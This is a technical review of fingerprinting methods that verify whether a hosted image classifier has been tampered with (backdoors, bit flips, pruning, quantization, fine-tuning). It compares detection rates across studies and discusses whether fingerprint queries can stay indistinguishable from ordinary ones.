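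A verifier who compares unrounded probabilities also has to decide how large a difference counts as tampering. Docena and colleagues dispute the guarantee of zero false positives because machines round differently, and they treat only a difference of at least 0.01 as an attack. A trojan changed the output of their small test network by 0.074. Storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32 changed it by about 0.000007, which they consider harmless. An owner who pays for the full-precision model might disagree, because a provider could do this to save money and the difference would fall below the threshold.

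### Other ways to search

Gradient ascent finds a nearby peak, which may not be the highest, so the result depends on the starting photograph. Docena and colleagues instead use a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. Their conditions describe the network, the allowed pixels and a typical trojan, which they assume increases 30% of the last layer's weights by between 0.05 and 0.25 and decreases the rest or leaves them the same. The solver looks for a picture of a speed-limit sign whose score for "stop" would rise by at least 1 after such a change.

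This approach avoids averaging over random directions, but it works only if the assumption about the attack is roughly right. It's also slow, because each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with 60 of them has about 10¹⁸ possible combinations. The solver took about a minute on a network of that size with 6,751 parameters. Trying the most likely combinations first let Docena and colleagues handle somewhat larger networks, but one with 180 ReLU neurons was still too large, and modern image classifiers have millions of weights.

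Kuttichira and colleagues proposed Bayesian Compromise Detection in 2022. Hoque and colleagues note that it finds sensitive samples by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of the candidates tried so far and uses that model to choose the next one. This requires a score for each candidate but no gradient. Bayesian optimisation generally works best with few variables, so it is hard to apply directly to the thousands of pixels in an image.

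### Training against modified copies

MiSentry makes the unknown Δw concrete by using real examples of tampering. It comes from a different research group, led by another He: Chaoxiang He, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models*. The owner first makes a "zoo" of modified copies of the original model. An optimiser then adjusts an image to maximise the difference between the original model's prediction and those of the copies. In outline, the quantity to maximise is

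(1/m) × [D(f(x), f′₁(x)) + … + D(f(x), f′ₘ(x))],

where f is the original model, f′₁ to f′ₘ are the modified copies, and D measures how far apart two predictions are.

Hoque and colleagues describe the search as meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that the result also works on new ones. Here the copies serve as the training tasks, and the owner hopes that an image that distinguishes the original from these copies will also distinguish it from an attacker's version.

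The zoo avoids several weaknesses of the gradient method. It needs no Taylor approximation, because the changes in the copies are realistic in size. The changes can be in any layer, and their directions are also realistic, so a copy with a backdoor differs from the original in much the same way as an attacker's backdoored model would.

However, the owner has to guess what kinds of tampering to expect. An image trained on pruned and fine-tuned copies might not react to a bit flip. There are many other possibilities, and CGCL-codes also cover knowledge distillation (training a new model to imitate the old one), several kinds of data poisoning, and "unlearning" (removing the influence of chosen training data). The copies take time to make, and the owner may have to make them again after a legitimate update. Hoque and colleagues used 12 copies per model when they reimplemented MiSentry.

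MiSentry has detected more tampering than the gradient method in later comparisons. *SDBF Steep Decision Boundary Fingerprinting* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After slight fine-tuning of the last layer, one MiSentry query revealed the change 84.9% of the time, compared with 35.4% for one sensitive sample. The advantage was smaller in the common test by Hoque and colleagues, with average flip rates of 20.8% for MiSentry and 13.0% for sensitive samples. The two studies used different modified models, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

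MiSentry also limits how unsure the original model may be about a fingerprint, since a provider could look for queries with unusual predictions. It measures this by the entropy of the class probabilities,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ),

which is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probabilities even out. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 give an entropy of 0.39, an even split between two classes gives 0.69, and an even split between three gives 1.10. MiSentry keeps the entropy of each fingerprint within a range taken from ordinary inputs. In the default setting that Hoque and colleagues used, this runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and a narrower range makes the fingerprints harder to recognise but also less sensitive.

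## Why do inputs near decision boundaries make good fingerprints?

A label changes only when another class becomes the most probable, so several methods search directly for inputs on which two or more classes nearly tie, without calculating how far the probabilities move.

Suppose a traffic-sign model gives one photograph a score of 5.00 for "stop" and 1.00 for "speed limit 60", and gives another photograph 2.05 and 2.00, with much lower scores for all other classes. Someone then alters the weights, which raises the speed-limit score by 0.1 for both photographs. The probability of "stop" falls from 98.2% to 98.0% for the first photograph, and the label stays the same. For the second, it falls from 51.2% to 48.8%, and the label changes to "speed limit 60".

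If the tampering had lowered the speed-limit score instead, neither label would have changed. The verifier can't know the direction in advance. A simple model is that tampering changes the gap between the two leading scores by a random amount, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the original gap is d, the flip rate is

p = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives 2.3% when the gap is twice σ, 15.9% when it equals σ, and 46.0% when it is a tenth of σ. If the inputs are independent, a check with a 99% detection probability needs 201 queries in the first case and 8 in the last.

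Even an input exactly tied between two classes has only a 50% chance of revealing a change, because half of all changes favour the class the model already returns. The owner can instead store two inputs, one just on each side of the same boundary. If the boundary shifts in either direction far enough to cross one of them, that input's prediction changes.

An input can also be so close to a decision boundary that its label depends on how the processor rounds. Schlögl and colleagues search for such inputs so that a label can reveal whether a model is running on the hardware its licence allows. A verifier who wants to check only the weights wants inputs slightly further from the boundary.

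### Searching until the label changes

The BADV inputs in the MNIST tests were near decision boundaries, but making them required the model's gradients. PublicCheck, Wang and colleagues' method, doesn't use gradients or weights. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers called a latent code and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Changing the code slightly tends to alter the image's colour or texture instead of adding noise, as changing pixels one by one does.

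A fingerprint is made as follows:

1. Encode a training image as a latent code z.
2. Find the smallest change to z that makes the original model give the decoded picture a different label.
3. Add random variations of that change to z and decode the results.
4. Discard pictures that differ too much from a set of reference images, pick one of the rest at random, and store it with the original model's label.

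These pictures lie close to the boundary, on both sides of it. For step 2, the search tries random changes to the code and moves towards those that narrow the gap between the most likely class and the second most likely, usually for fewer than 100 rounds. The gap is calculated from class probabilities, so whoever makes the fingerprints this way needs access to those probabilities, but the verifier who later uses the fingerprints needs only labels.

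Wang and colleagues tested most directly whether inputs closer to the boundary make better fingerprints. They varied the noise scale, which controls how far the pictures in step 3 spread around the boundary.

| Noise scale | Detected with 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | Time to make one face image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 100% | 44.4 s |
| 0.05 | 59.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 9.1 s |
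| 0.10 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 95.5% | 4.8 s |
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 84.3% | 1.2 s |

Inputs closer to the boundary detected more tampering but took longer to make. Going from 0.05 to 0.01 took almost five times as long and raised the detection rate by only six percentage points, much as the bell-curve model would suggest.

At a noise scale of 0.05, the measured rate for two queries was 94.9%, well above the 83.2% expected if they were independent. Inputs drawn independently from one pool can't exceed that expected rate, so the queries probably complemented each other. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of extra queries to each one testing a different part of the boundary.

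The main experiments used three backdoor attacks, each successful more than 95% of the time, and pruning that removed 15% to 24% of the weights. Two queries detected the backdoors more than 93% of the time on MNIST, 97.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and almost always on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. Five queries detected all the backdoors and all the pruning on these datasets.

A single query detected tampering more often on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has 10. For backdoors, the detection rates were over 88% and 76%, respectively. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to models with more classes having more complicated decision boundaries.

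Another experiment tested fingerprints made from images of a single class, to simulate having little data. Two such fingerprints detected the backdoors 92.1% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the images came from five classes. The backdoors apparently moved boundaries in many places, including some far from the class the attacker targeted.

### Letting customers check

PublicCheck is named after public verification, which lets people other than the owner check the model. Wang and colleagues consider a market where a broker sells access to a model that another company developed and a third company hosts. Neither the broker nor the customers have a copy of the model, so they can't make a reference themselves.

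The developer therefore gives the original model to an independent server, along with an encrypted sample of training data. The server trains the autoencoder once and produces a large stock of fingerprints. A customer pays for a few (about seven in the experiments), sends these pictures to the provider's API and compares the labels. This takes less than 0.2 seconds per picture.

Each fingerprint is meant for one user and expires after a limited time. Otherwise the provider could record the pictures and their correct labels, then replay the labels whenever the same pictures arrived. The server has to keep making new fingerprints, which is why Wang and colleagues emphasize speed.

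Under this arrangement, the customer has to trust the server instead of the provider. If the server leaks its stock of fingerprints or colludes with the provider, a tampered model can pass every check. The server can also check only whether the API behaves like the model it received, not whether that model was sound.

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, also assume a trusted third party, but they see little point in making fingerprints without the weights, because the owner has the weights and can make the fingerprints before handing them over. They add that anyone who makes fingerprints by querying a model they can't inspect may be recording the behaviour of an already compromised model.

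The first objection is mostly right for neural networks, but a search without gradients still helps when the model arrives as a sealed program or isn't a neural network. The second objection doesn't apply when the developer sends the model directly to the server, as in PublicCheck's main design.

Since a provider can buy fingerprints like any other customer, some will leak. Bai, He and colleagues simulated a leak by giving an attacker 1,000 fingerprints made with their method, IBSF. The attacker trained a tampered model to keep the original labels on all of them. Detection with the leaked fingerprints fell to zero, while detection with new ones fell by only about 10%. Bai, He and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the variety of the source photographs, which puts the fingerprints near different parts of the boundary. A leak therefore does limited damage to customers whose own fingerprints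 weren't leaked.

### Where many classes meet

A tie between more than two classes can get past the 50% limit. Suppose K classes are exactly tied, and tampering is equally likely to push any one of them to the top. The original label then survives with probability 1/K, so the flip rate is

p = 1 − 1/K.

If an input's top classes are exactly tied and tampering is equally likely to put any of them first, the chance that the predicted label changes is 50% for two classes, 75% for four and 90% for ten. In practice the tie is never exact, and the tampering may favour some classes or leave the scores almost unchanged.

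An optimiser has a good chance of finding such ties near an ordinary photograph, because an image has so many pixel values to adjust. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and a ten-way tie imposes only nine equations on them. That typically leaves 3,063 dimensions in which the image can vary without breaking the tie. On a map, three countries meet only at a single point and four hardly ever do, because a map has just two dimensions.

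*AID* (2021), by Aramoon, Chen and Qu, was an early method based on this idea. It needed at most four inputs, called edge-points, to detect eight kinds of tampering from the top label alone, with no false positives. Bai, He and colleagues explain that AID makes these inputs by minimising the variance of the scores across all classes, which is zero when every class has the same score.

*Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) describes a similar method that minimises the variance of the model's output probabilities. It needs those probabilities but not the model's gradients. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the altered images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 55 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about half a step on the 0–255 scale. These images could be used to detect changes of about 0.0001 in the model's parameters.

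IBSF makes the number of tied classes adjustable. The owner chooses a subset C_sub of K classes, by default those that the model already ranks highest for the photograph, and maximises the partial entropy

H_partial(x) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ, summed over the classes i in C_sub,

where yᵢ is the probability of class i. For K of 3 or more, this is largest when each chosen class has a probability of 1/K and the others have none.

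The case K = 2 is slightly different. The function −y log y peaks at y = 1/e, or about 0.37, so at the maximum two classes have probability 0.37 each and the remaining 0.26 goes to other classes. The top two still tie, but a third class's probability may not be far below theirs.

Starting from a normal photograph x₀, IBSF repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = Clip_ε(xₖ + η∇H_partial(xₖ)).

k is the round number, ∇H_partial is the gradient of H_partial with respect to the pixels, η is the step size, and Clip_ε keeps the total change to the photograph within a limit ε. This is the same projected gradient ascent that produces sensitive samples, but it maximises a different quantity.

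The new quantity contains no derivatives, so maximising it takes much less computation. Bai, He and colleagues timed IBSF, PublicCheck and sensitive samples on one graphics card:

| Model and dataset | IBSF | PublicCheck | Sensitive samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 s | 0.69 s | 1.32 s |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 3.91 s | 17.12 s | 141.36 s |
| ViT-L-32, ImageNet | 8.41 s | 18.12 s | 193.21 s |

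ViT-L-32 has about 307 million weights, so the cost is still modest for a large image classifier. IBSF also used the least memory.

Bai, He and colleagues made ten tampered models for each type of tampering and tested each 100 times with randomly chosen fingerprints. One of the hardest types to detect was a targeted attack, which changes the model as little as possible while making it misclassify a chosen image. On CIFAR-10, a single query detected this attack 35.7% of the time with K = 2 and 65.2% with K = 10. If queries are independent, a 99% chance of detecting the attack therefore requires 11 queries with K = 2 but only 5 with K = 10.

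IBSF did about as well as PublicCheck when K = 2, where both use boundaries between two classes. With K = 10, it detected the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 more than twice as often, so most of its advantage seems to come from the extra classes.

Sensitive samples detected trojans slightly better than IBSF with K = 2, by 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on the traffic signs. Bai, He and colleagues attribute this to trojans mainly altering the last layer, whose weights sensitive samples target. IBSF outperformed sensitive samples as K increased.

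They also report perfect detection in every case with five queries and a large enough K. At a detection rate of 65.2% per query, five independent queries would miss about 5 attacks in 1,000, so the perfect score may be rounded.

### Does sensitivity grow with log K?

Bai, He and colleagues offer a proof that more tied classes make an input more sensitive. They define sensitivity as the average cross-entropy between the model's probabilities before and after tampering. If yᵢ is the original probability of class i and Δyᵢ is the change, then

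S(x) = −Σ (yᵢ + E[Δyᵢ]) log yᵢ,

where E[Δyᵢ] is the average change over all the tampering that might occur. They assume that tampering is equally likely to move the boundary in any direction, so that E[Δyᵢ] = 0 for every class. What remains is the Shannon entropy of the original probabilities, −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ. For K classes with a probability of 1/K each, this equals log K, which increases with K.

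The formula also gives log K when nobody has tampered with the model. Every Δyᵢ is then zero, so their average is zero too, and the cross-entropy between a set of probabilities and itself is the entropy of that set, which here is log K. The result would be the same for one flipped bit as for heavy retraining. So the proof shows that the original model is less certain where more classes tie, which is true by construction, but not that tampering has a larger effect there.

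A better measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which subtracts the entropy of the new probabilities from the cross-entropy and is zero when nothing changes. Suppose tampering adds small independent random amounts to the K tied scores, each with variance s². To a good approximation, the average divergence is then

(s²/2)(1 − 1/K).

This depends on the size of the tampering and contains the same factor, 1 − 1/K, as the flip rate for an exact tie. Both calculations support the claim that more classes help, but the benefit levels off. From K = 2 to K = 10, 1 − 1/K grows 1.8-fold, while log K grows 3.3-fold and has no upper limit.

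The measured detection rate for the targeted attack grew by a factor of 1.83. Exact ties would give a factor of 1.8, from 50% to 90%, but the close match is partly luck because both measured rates were well below those values. Still, the experiments are better evidence for using many classes than the proof is.

In a conference abstract for their later method, Bai, Li and colleagues wrote that boundary-based fingerprinting still lacked a theoretical explanation of why inputs near a boundary are more sensitive. Xiaofan Bai was the lead author of both this paper and the earlier one.

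### Steep boundaries

The flip rate Φ(−d/σ) depends on the gap d and on σ, which measures how much tampering moves the gap. The methods so far reduce d. In *SDBF*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) try to increase σ as well by looking for places where the boundary is steep, meaning a small change has a large effect on the scores.

Two inputs can be equally close to a tie between labels but differ in how sensitive they are to a change in a weight. For example, a model might score "stop" 0.05 above "speed limit 60" for both inputs, while a neuron that feeds the "stop" score outputs 1 for the first input and 10 for the second. If an attacker reduces the weight on that connection by 0.01, the "stop" score falls by 0.01 for the first input, which leaves the label unchanged, and by 0.1 for the second, which flips it.

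SDBF looks for both properties at once. As Hoque and colleagues write it, the method minimises

var(y_sub) − λ‖y_sub‖₂,

where y_sub now stands for the scores of the K top classes before the softmax, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A low variance brings the scores close together, and a large length ‖y_sub‖₂ makes them large.

The two aims are compatible because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Three classes are tied whether their scores are all 2 or all 20. The larger scores usually come from stronger activity in the neurons below, which amplifies the effect of changes to the weights.

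The size of the scores is only a proxy for steepness. For example, a score can be large because the last layer adds a constant to it, which doesn't amplify anything. But the size of the scores is easier to compute than the true sensitivity. According to the SDBF team, computing the true sensitivity would require second derivatives, and standard software couldn't optimise many fingerprints in parallel because it adds up the weight gradients of all the images in a batch. Steepness could also amplify rounding differences between processors, which makes it more important to test the fingerprints on several kinds of hardware.

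SDBF also includes a Max Boundary Coverage Strategy, which spreads the fingerprints over more of the decision boundary. Choosing fingerprints only for steepness could put them all near one stretch of the boundary, and they would then miss tampering that moved only other stretches.

The SDBF team compared the boundary methods on ImageNet. The table shows how often a single query detected three kinds of tampering.

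| Method | Slight fine-tuning of the last layer | Targeted attack | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| PublicCheck | 42.5% | 65.2% | 88.3% |
| IBSF, K = 2 | 56.3% | 75.6% | 90.4% |
| IBSF, K = 4 | 68.9% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| IBSF, K = 10 | 88.7% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| SDBF, K = 2 | 62.1% | 81.5% | 90.5% |
| SDBF, K = 4 | 83.2% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| SDBF, K = 10 | 91.4% | 92.7% | 94.7% |

Steepness helped most when few classes were tied. For the fine-tuned model, SDBF led IBSF by 14.3 percentage points with K = 4 and by 2.7 with K = 10. By the formula for independent queries, SDBF would need one fewer query than IBSF for a 99% chance of detecting this model at each value of K in the table (two instead of three when K = 10, for example). The number of tied classes made a larger difference than steepness did.

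For quantization, even two tied classes gave about 90%, far above the 50% maximum under the simple model. Quantization may have changed the scores enough for some of ImageNet's other 998 classes to score higher than both, in which case the number of tied classes would hardly matter. The same happened with bit flips, which damaged the network so badly that it could no longer classify anything properly.

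The people who ran this comparison designed two of the methods in the table, but the order was the same in the common test by Hoque and colleagues, who did not help design either. The average flip rates in that test were 49.4% for SDBF, 45.8% for IBSF and about 29% for PublicCheck.

A method that relies on steep boundaries might fail on a model whose boundaries are smooth. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify images correctly even when they have been altered to fool it, tends to smooth its boundaries. The SDBF paper therefore tested the method on two large CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way, after slightly fine-tuning their last layers. SDBF took a little longer to make fingerprints and detected slightly less tampering with K = 2, but it remained effective with larger K.

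The team's explanation is that adversarial training smooths the boundary between the correct class and one wrong class at a time, and doesn't directly smooth the places where three or more classes meet. The detection rates would also fit a simpler explanation, that those places become smoother too but the label still flips easily because so many classes are tied. Measuring the steepness there before and after adversarial training would help distinguish the two explanations, but the team left for future work the question of how such training reshapes the boundaries.

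## Which modifications do fingerprints catch, and which do they miss?

Most comparisons of these methods come from people who designed one of them, and each team chose its own models and its own tampering. The broadest comparison is by Hoque and colleagues, who designed none of the five methods they tested. They used three image classifiers (ResNet-50, MobileNetV3, which is small enough for a phone, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer) and three datasets (traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). For each of the nine combinations they made five modified models from each of six families, or 270 in total:

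- Last-layer fine-tuning trained only the last layer, in small steps. It stopped as soon as one prediction changed on a set of probe images, or after 5,000 steps.
- The targeted attack adjusted the weights of two classes so that one chosen image got the wrong label, while trying to preserve all other labels.
- The backdoor attack retrained the whole network after adding a checkerboard trigger to 10% of the training images. The trigger was meant to work 90% of the time and cost at most three percentage points of accuracy.
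- The bit-flip attack changed at most five bits in a copy of the model with 8-bit weights, favouring bits that altered few predictions.
- Quantization stored the weights with 8, 7, 6, 5 or 4 bits.
- Pruning set the smallest 5% to 40% of the weights to zero.

For each combination, they ran 500 fingerprints from each method and 500 ordinary images through all 30 modified models. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed, which is the chance that a single query reveals the modification if the provider treats all queries alike.

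| Modification | SDBF | IBSF | PublicCheck | MiSentry | Sensitive samples | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 79.42 | 76.25 | 49.76 | 38.71 | 30.61 | 6.44 |
| Quantization | 66.39 | 61.04 | 51.72 | 43.02 | 18.76 | 21.09 |
| Pruning | 62.04 | 61.39 | 40.84 | 28.06 | 9.68 | 11.61 |
| Bit flips | 48.01 | 47.24 | 25.74 | 10.02 | 0.03 | 2.33 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 21.36 | 15.47 | 2.46 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
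| Targeted attack | 18.95 | 13.19 | 5.61 | 4.48 | 18.88 | 0.86 |
| Average | 49.4 | 45.8 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 13.0 | 7.1 |

Backdoors were the easiest to catch with fingerprints. Even the weakest method reacted to them almost five times as often as ordinary images did. Fingerprints save less against quantization, because it changes many ordinary labels too: a 95% chance of detecting it takes 13 ordinary images or 3 SDBF fingerprints. (The bit-flip models also had 8-bit weights, so some of the changes in that row may come from rounding the weights and not from the flipped bits.)

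Light fine-tuning and the targeted attack were much harder to detect, and no method detected either more than 22% of the time. Both changed fewer than 1% of ordinary labels, but missing the targeted attack is more dangerous because the attacker needs only one wrong label.

Backdoors may have been easier to detect here because of how long they were trained. The backdoor training continued until the trigger worked, whereas the fine-tuning stopped at the first sign of an effect, so the two probably changed the weights by very different amounts. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares backdoors with plain fine-tuning at the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. It tests AID, the early method that tries to tie all the classes. One AID input detected the backdoor 61.6% of the time and the fine-tuning 25.4% on CIFAR-10,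 but the rates were 47.8% and 51.0% on traffic signs, and 29.3% and 27.4% on photographs of flowers. A gently trained backdoor can therefore be about as hard to detect as ordinary fine-tuning.

### How many queries light fine-tuning takes

SDBF's flip rate for last-layer fine-tuning is 0.2136, so by the formula for independent queries, the verifier needs 13 SDBF fingerprints for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed label. The table applies the same formula to the rates Hoque and colleagues measured for three of the families.

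| Inputs | Backdoor | Targeted attack | Last-layer fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 2 | 15 | 13 |
| IBSF | 3 | 22 | 18 |
| PublicCheck | 5 | 52 | 121 |
| MiSentry | 7 | 66 | 598 |
| Sensitive samples | 9 | 15 | about 30,000 |
| Ordinary images | 46 | 347 | 1,247 |

The figure of 30,000 queries is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a rate of 0.01% corresponds to just two or three changed labels in 22,500 tests. One more or one fewer changed label would move the estimate by thousands of queries.

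The overall averages are a poor guide to how many fingerprints to send. SDBF's average of 49.4% suggests that five queries are enough for 95% detection, but they would catch the light fine-tuning only about 70% of the time. For sensitive samples, the average of 13.0% suggests that 22 queries are enough, but they would catch the same fine-tuning only about 0.2% of the time.

Each row of the flip-rate table is an average over 45 modified models, so the query counts for a single family can also be too low. If SDBF's flip rate were 40% for half of the fine-tuned models and 2.72% for the other half, the average would still be 21.36%. But 13 queries would catch a randomly chosen fine-tuned model only 65% of the time, and the less affected models would need 109 queries each. The quantization row mixes 8-bit models, which probably behaved almost like the original, with 4-bit models, which probably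 differed more.

### Why sensitive samples did so much worse than before

In four of the six families, sensitive samples caught modifications less often than ordinary images did. The original paper, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, reports detecting the stop-sign attack 87.7% of the time with one well-chosen sample, and every attack more than 99.95% of the time with fewer than ten. Despite the apparent conflict, both sets of results can be correct because the experiments differed in several ways.

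The flip rate clearly depends on the kind of modification. In the 2026 data, it ranged from 0.01% for light fine-tuning to 30.6% for backdoors, although the sensitive samples, networks and code were the same in every row. The original experiments included nothing like that fine-tuning. In the conference paper, reducing the chance of a miss to one in a hundred million took 332 ordinary images for the stop-sign attack and 74 for the face-recognition trojan. This implies that the attacks changed about 5% and 22% of ordinary labels, respectively, compared with 0.24% for the light fine-tuning.

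Sensitive samples caught the 2026 backdoors only 30.6% of the time, whereas a randomly picked sensitive sample had caught the stop-sign attack about 73% of the time. The size of the change doesn't explain this gap, because the backdoors changed 6.4% of ordinary labels, slightly more than the stop-sign attack did. The other explanations are conjectures, because nobody has changed one factor at a time.

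The architecture is one possible explanation. The original attacks targeted seven-layer networks and VGG-16, which are much simpler than ResNet-50 or a vision transformer. Docena and colleagues had already warned that the gradient search may fail to converge, and this could happen more often in deeper networks. However, in ImageNet tests for the SDBF paper by Bai, Li and colleagues, a single sensitive sample caught a backdoor 67.1% of the time, so a harder dataset with 1,000 classes is not enough to make the method fail.

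The rules for altering the images also differed. Hoque et al. rounded every pixel value to one of 256 levels, as an ordinary image file does, and limited the total change to each image to an L2 distance of 5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. (The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.) In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows each value to change by about 3 of the 255 brightness steps if the change is spread evenly. He et al. instead limited the change relative to the size of the original pixel values, and their published procedure has no rounding step. SDBF and IBSF still achieved high flip rates under the stricter rules, but those rules may have hurt sensitive samples more.

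The 2026 version also came from adapted code, whose log-probability objective can reward changes that don't affect the top label. This objective might favour images that produce strong activations but lie further from the decision boundary than an average photograph, which would explain why the samples did worse than ordinary images. Measuring the gap between the top two scores before and after the optimisation would test this.

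### What other comparisons found

Sensitive samples were not the only method whose rates fell. The SDBF paper and the 2026 study both fine-tuned only the last layer, at a learning rate of 0.00001, and measured how often one query revealed it:

| Method | SDBF paper, ImageNet | 2026 study, average |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 91.4% | 21.36% |
| IBSF | 88.7% | 15.47% |
| MiSentry | 84.9% | 0.50% |
| PublicCheck | 42.5% | 2.46% |
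| Sensitive samples | 35.4% | 0.01% |

Stopping at the first changed prediction probably lowered the rates in the second column, since it would end the training very early, but it doesn't explain why MiSentry fell behind PublicCheck. Hoque and colleagues used the official code for IBSF and adapted the released code for PublicCheck and sensitive samples, but they wrote their own versions of SDBF and MiSentry. A different collection of training copies could have made MiSentry's fingerprints much weaker, so its low score may be due as much to the new version as to the method.

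The same caution applies to SDBF, but it ranked first in both studies even though the second team had to rebuild it. So the ranking of SDBF and IBSF above the other three methods is better supported than any particular detection rate.

Bit flips meant to break a model can be much easier to catch than flips meant to leave it working. A single sensitive sample caught bit flips 91.2% of the time in the SDBF paper and 0.03% of the time in the 2026 study. In the earlier IBSF paper, Bai, He and colleagues flipped the most damaging bit they could find, to ruin the model's accuracy. Hoque and colleagues looked for flips that would go unnoticed.

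The IBSF comparison and the 2026 study found similar changes hard to detect. Two attacks in the IBSF comparison involved a single training image. One forced a wrong label on it by retraining the last layer, and the other mislabelled it and retrained every layer. PublicCheck and sensitive samples caught both much less often than they caught backdoors, pruning or bit flips on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and sometimes missed them even with five queries. But IBSF caught the targeted attack 65.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 with ten tied classes, compared with 13.2% in the 2026 study, where the attacker also tried to preserve the other labels.

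Wang and colleagues, who designed PublicCheck, report that two of their fingerprints caught compression on CIFAR-10 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for two sensitive samples. They describe the compression settings as the same for both methods. However, 84.4% is exactly the rate reported for two samples in the original sensitive-sample paper. The experiment in that paper used a different network and compressed it by reducing its precision, whereas Wang and colleagues pruned theirs. If they took the figure from the earlier paper, the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

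One proposed explanation for why sensitive samples miss pruning is that pruning removes weights with low activation, while the fingerprints react mainly to weights with high activation. The 2026 detection rates for pruning fit this explanation, with 9.7% for sensitive samples and 11.6% for ordinary images. But sensitive samples also did worse than ordinary images against quantization, which rounds weights whether or not they are active, so this can't be the whole explanation.

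The number of classes can also matter. In tests by Gao and colleagues, AID did much worse on a model that distinguished 102 types of flower than on one for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes. When the models were fine-tuned at a learning rate of one billionth, one AID input detected the change 20.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 3.8% on the flowers. The search probably could no longer tie the scores of all the classes. Using a similar method, Gao and colleagues found that after 1,000 rounds the spread of the scores relative to their mean was 0.07 with 10 classes and 41.95 with 102. IBSF and SDBF avoid this problem by tying the scores of only a chosen subset of classes.

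Gao and colleagues' own method, which stores pairs of images on opposite sides of a boundary, caught the same fine-tuning 77.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 74.0% on the flowers. With a learning rate ten times smaller, it still caught 49.7% and 68.3%. Changes in the weights may not account for all of these later detections. At 32-bit precision, adding one ten-billionth to a typical weight of 0.01 rounds back to the same number, so many weights would have stayed exactly the same. But both tests used ResNets, which also store running averages of their activations, and training can update those averages whatever the learning rate. Repeating the test with the averages frozen would show how much of the detection came from the weights.

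## Can a fingerprint be sensitive and still look like an ordinary query?

A check is informative only if the provider handles the check's queries the same way as ordinary ones. The flip rates given so far come from experiments in which the altered model answered every query, so they don't apply to a dishonest provider who can tell which queries are checks.

Wang and colleagues designed PublicCheck's fingerprint queries to look like ordinary ones. They argue that a provider that can't tell the two apart can't interfere with the checks without harming its service, because it would have to treat every query as a check. A provider that answered every query with the original model would be giving customers the model they paid for.

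Researchers first tried to hide fingerprints by making them look natural. In one early paper, He and colleagues ruled out any "random or weird input". Bai and colleagues describe IBSF's fingerprints as almost indistinguishable from the original photographs, and print examples for comparison.

The designers didn't always agree about which pictures looked natural. Bai and colleagues thought PublicCheck's pictures were the easiest to notice, and pointed to a wolf with a distorted eye. Wang and colleagues had already complained that sensitive samples looked less natural than PublicCheck's pictures. Using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a person, they found that about 25% of PublicCheck's candidates were smooth enough to pass their filter, compared with 1% of sensitive samples.

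But looking ordinary to a person isn't enough, because the provider has the model. The two photographs from earlier both look like stop signs to a person, but the model labels one "stop" with a probability of 98.2% and the other with 51.2%, which is nearly a tie. A fingerprint is useful because of how the model responds to it, and the provider can observe that response. Limiting the changes to the pixels doesn't hide this response, since these methods work by finding tiny changes that have a large effect on the model.

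Besides checking how the fingerprints looked, Wang and colleagues compared the model's confidence on fingerprints and on ordinary images. They also trained classifiers to separate the two, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. This was reasonable evidence at the time, but it shows only that those tests failed to tell fingerprints from ordinary images.

### The sensitivity-detectability theorem

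Hoque and colleagues proved that no fingerprint can be much more sensitive than ordinary inputs without being statistically different from them. The theorem uses total variation distance and balanced accuracy.

Let F be the distribution that fingerprints come from and G the distribution of ordinary inputs. For any set of inputs A, write F(A) for the chance that a fingerprint falls in A and G(A) for the chance that an ordinary input does. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two over all possible sets:

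TV(F, G) = max |F(A) − G(A)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, if 30% of fingerprints but 10% of ordinary images are darker than some level, the distance is at least 0.2.

Balanced accuracy measures how well a rule separates fingerprints from ordinary inputs. It is the average of the percentage of fingerprints and the percentage of ordinary inputs that the rule classifies correctly. A coin toss scores 50%. A rule that calls every query ordinary also scores 50%, even if 99.9% of queries are ordinary and the rule is right 99.9% of the time.

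Any such rule amounts to choosing a set A and calling everything in it a fingerprint. The rule is right about a share F(A) of the fingerprints and 1 − G(A) of the ordinary inputs, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + F(A) − G(A))/2. The best possible rule therefore scores

BA = (1 + TV(F, G))/2.

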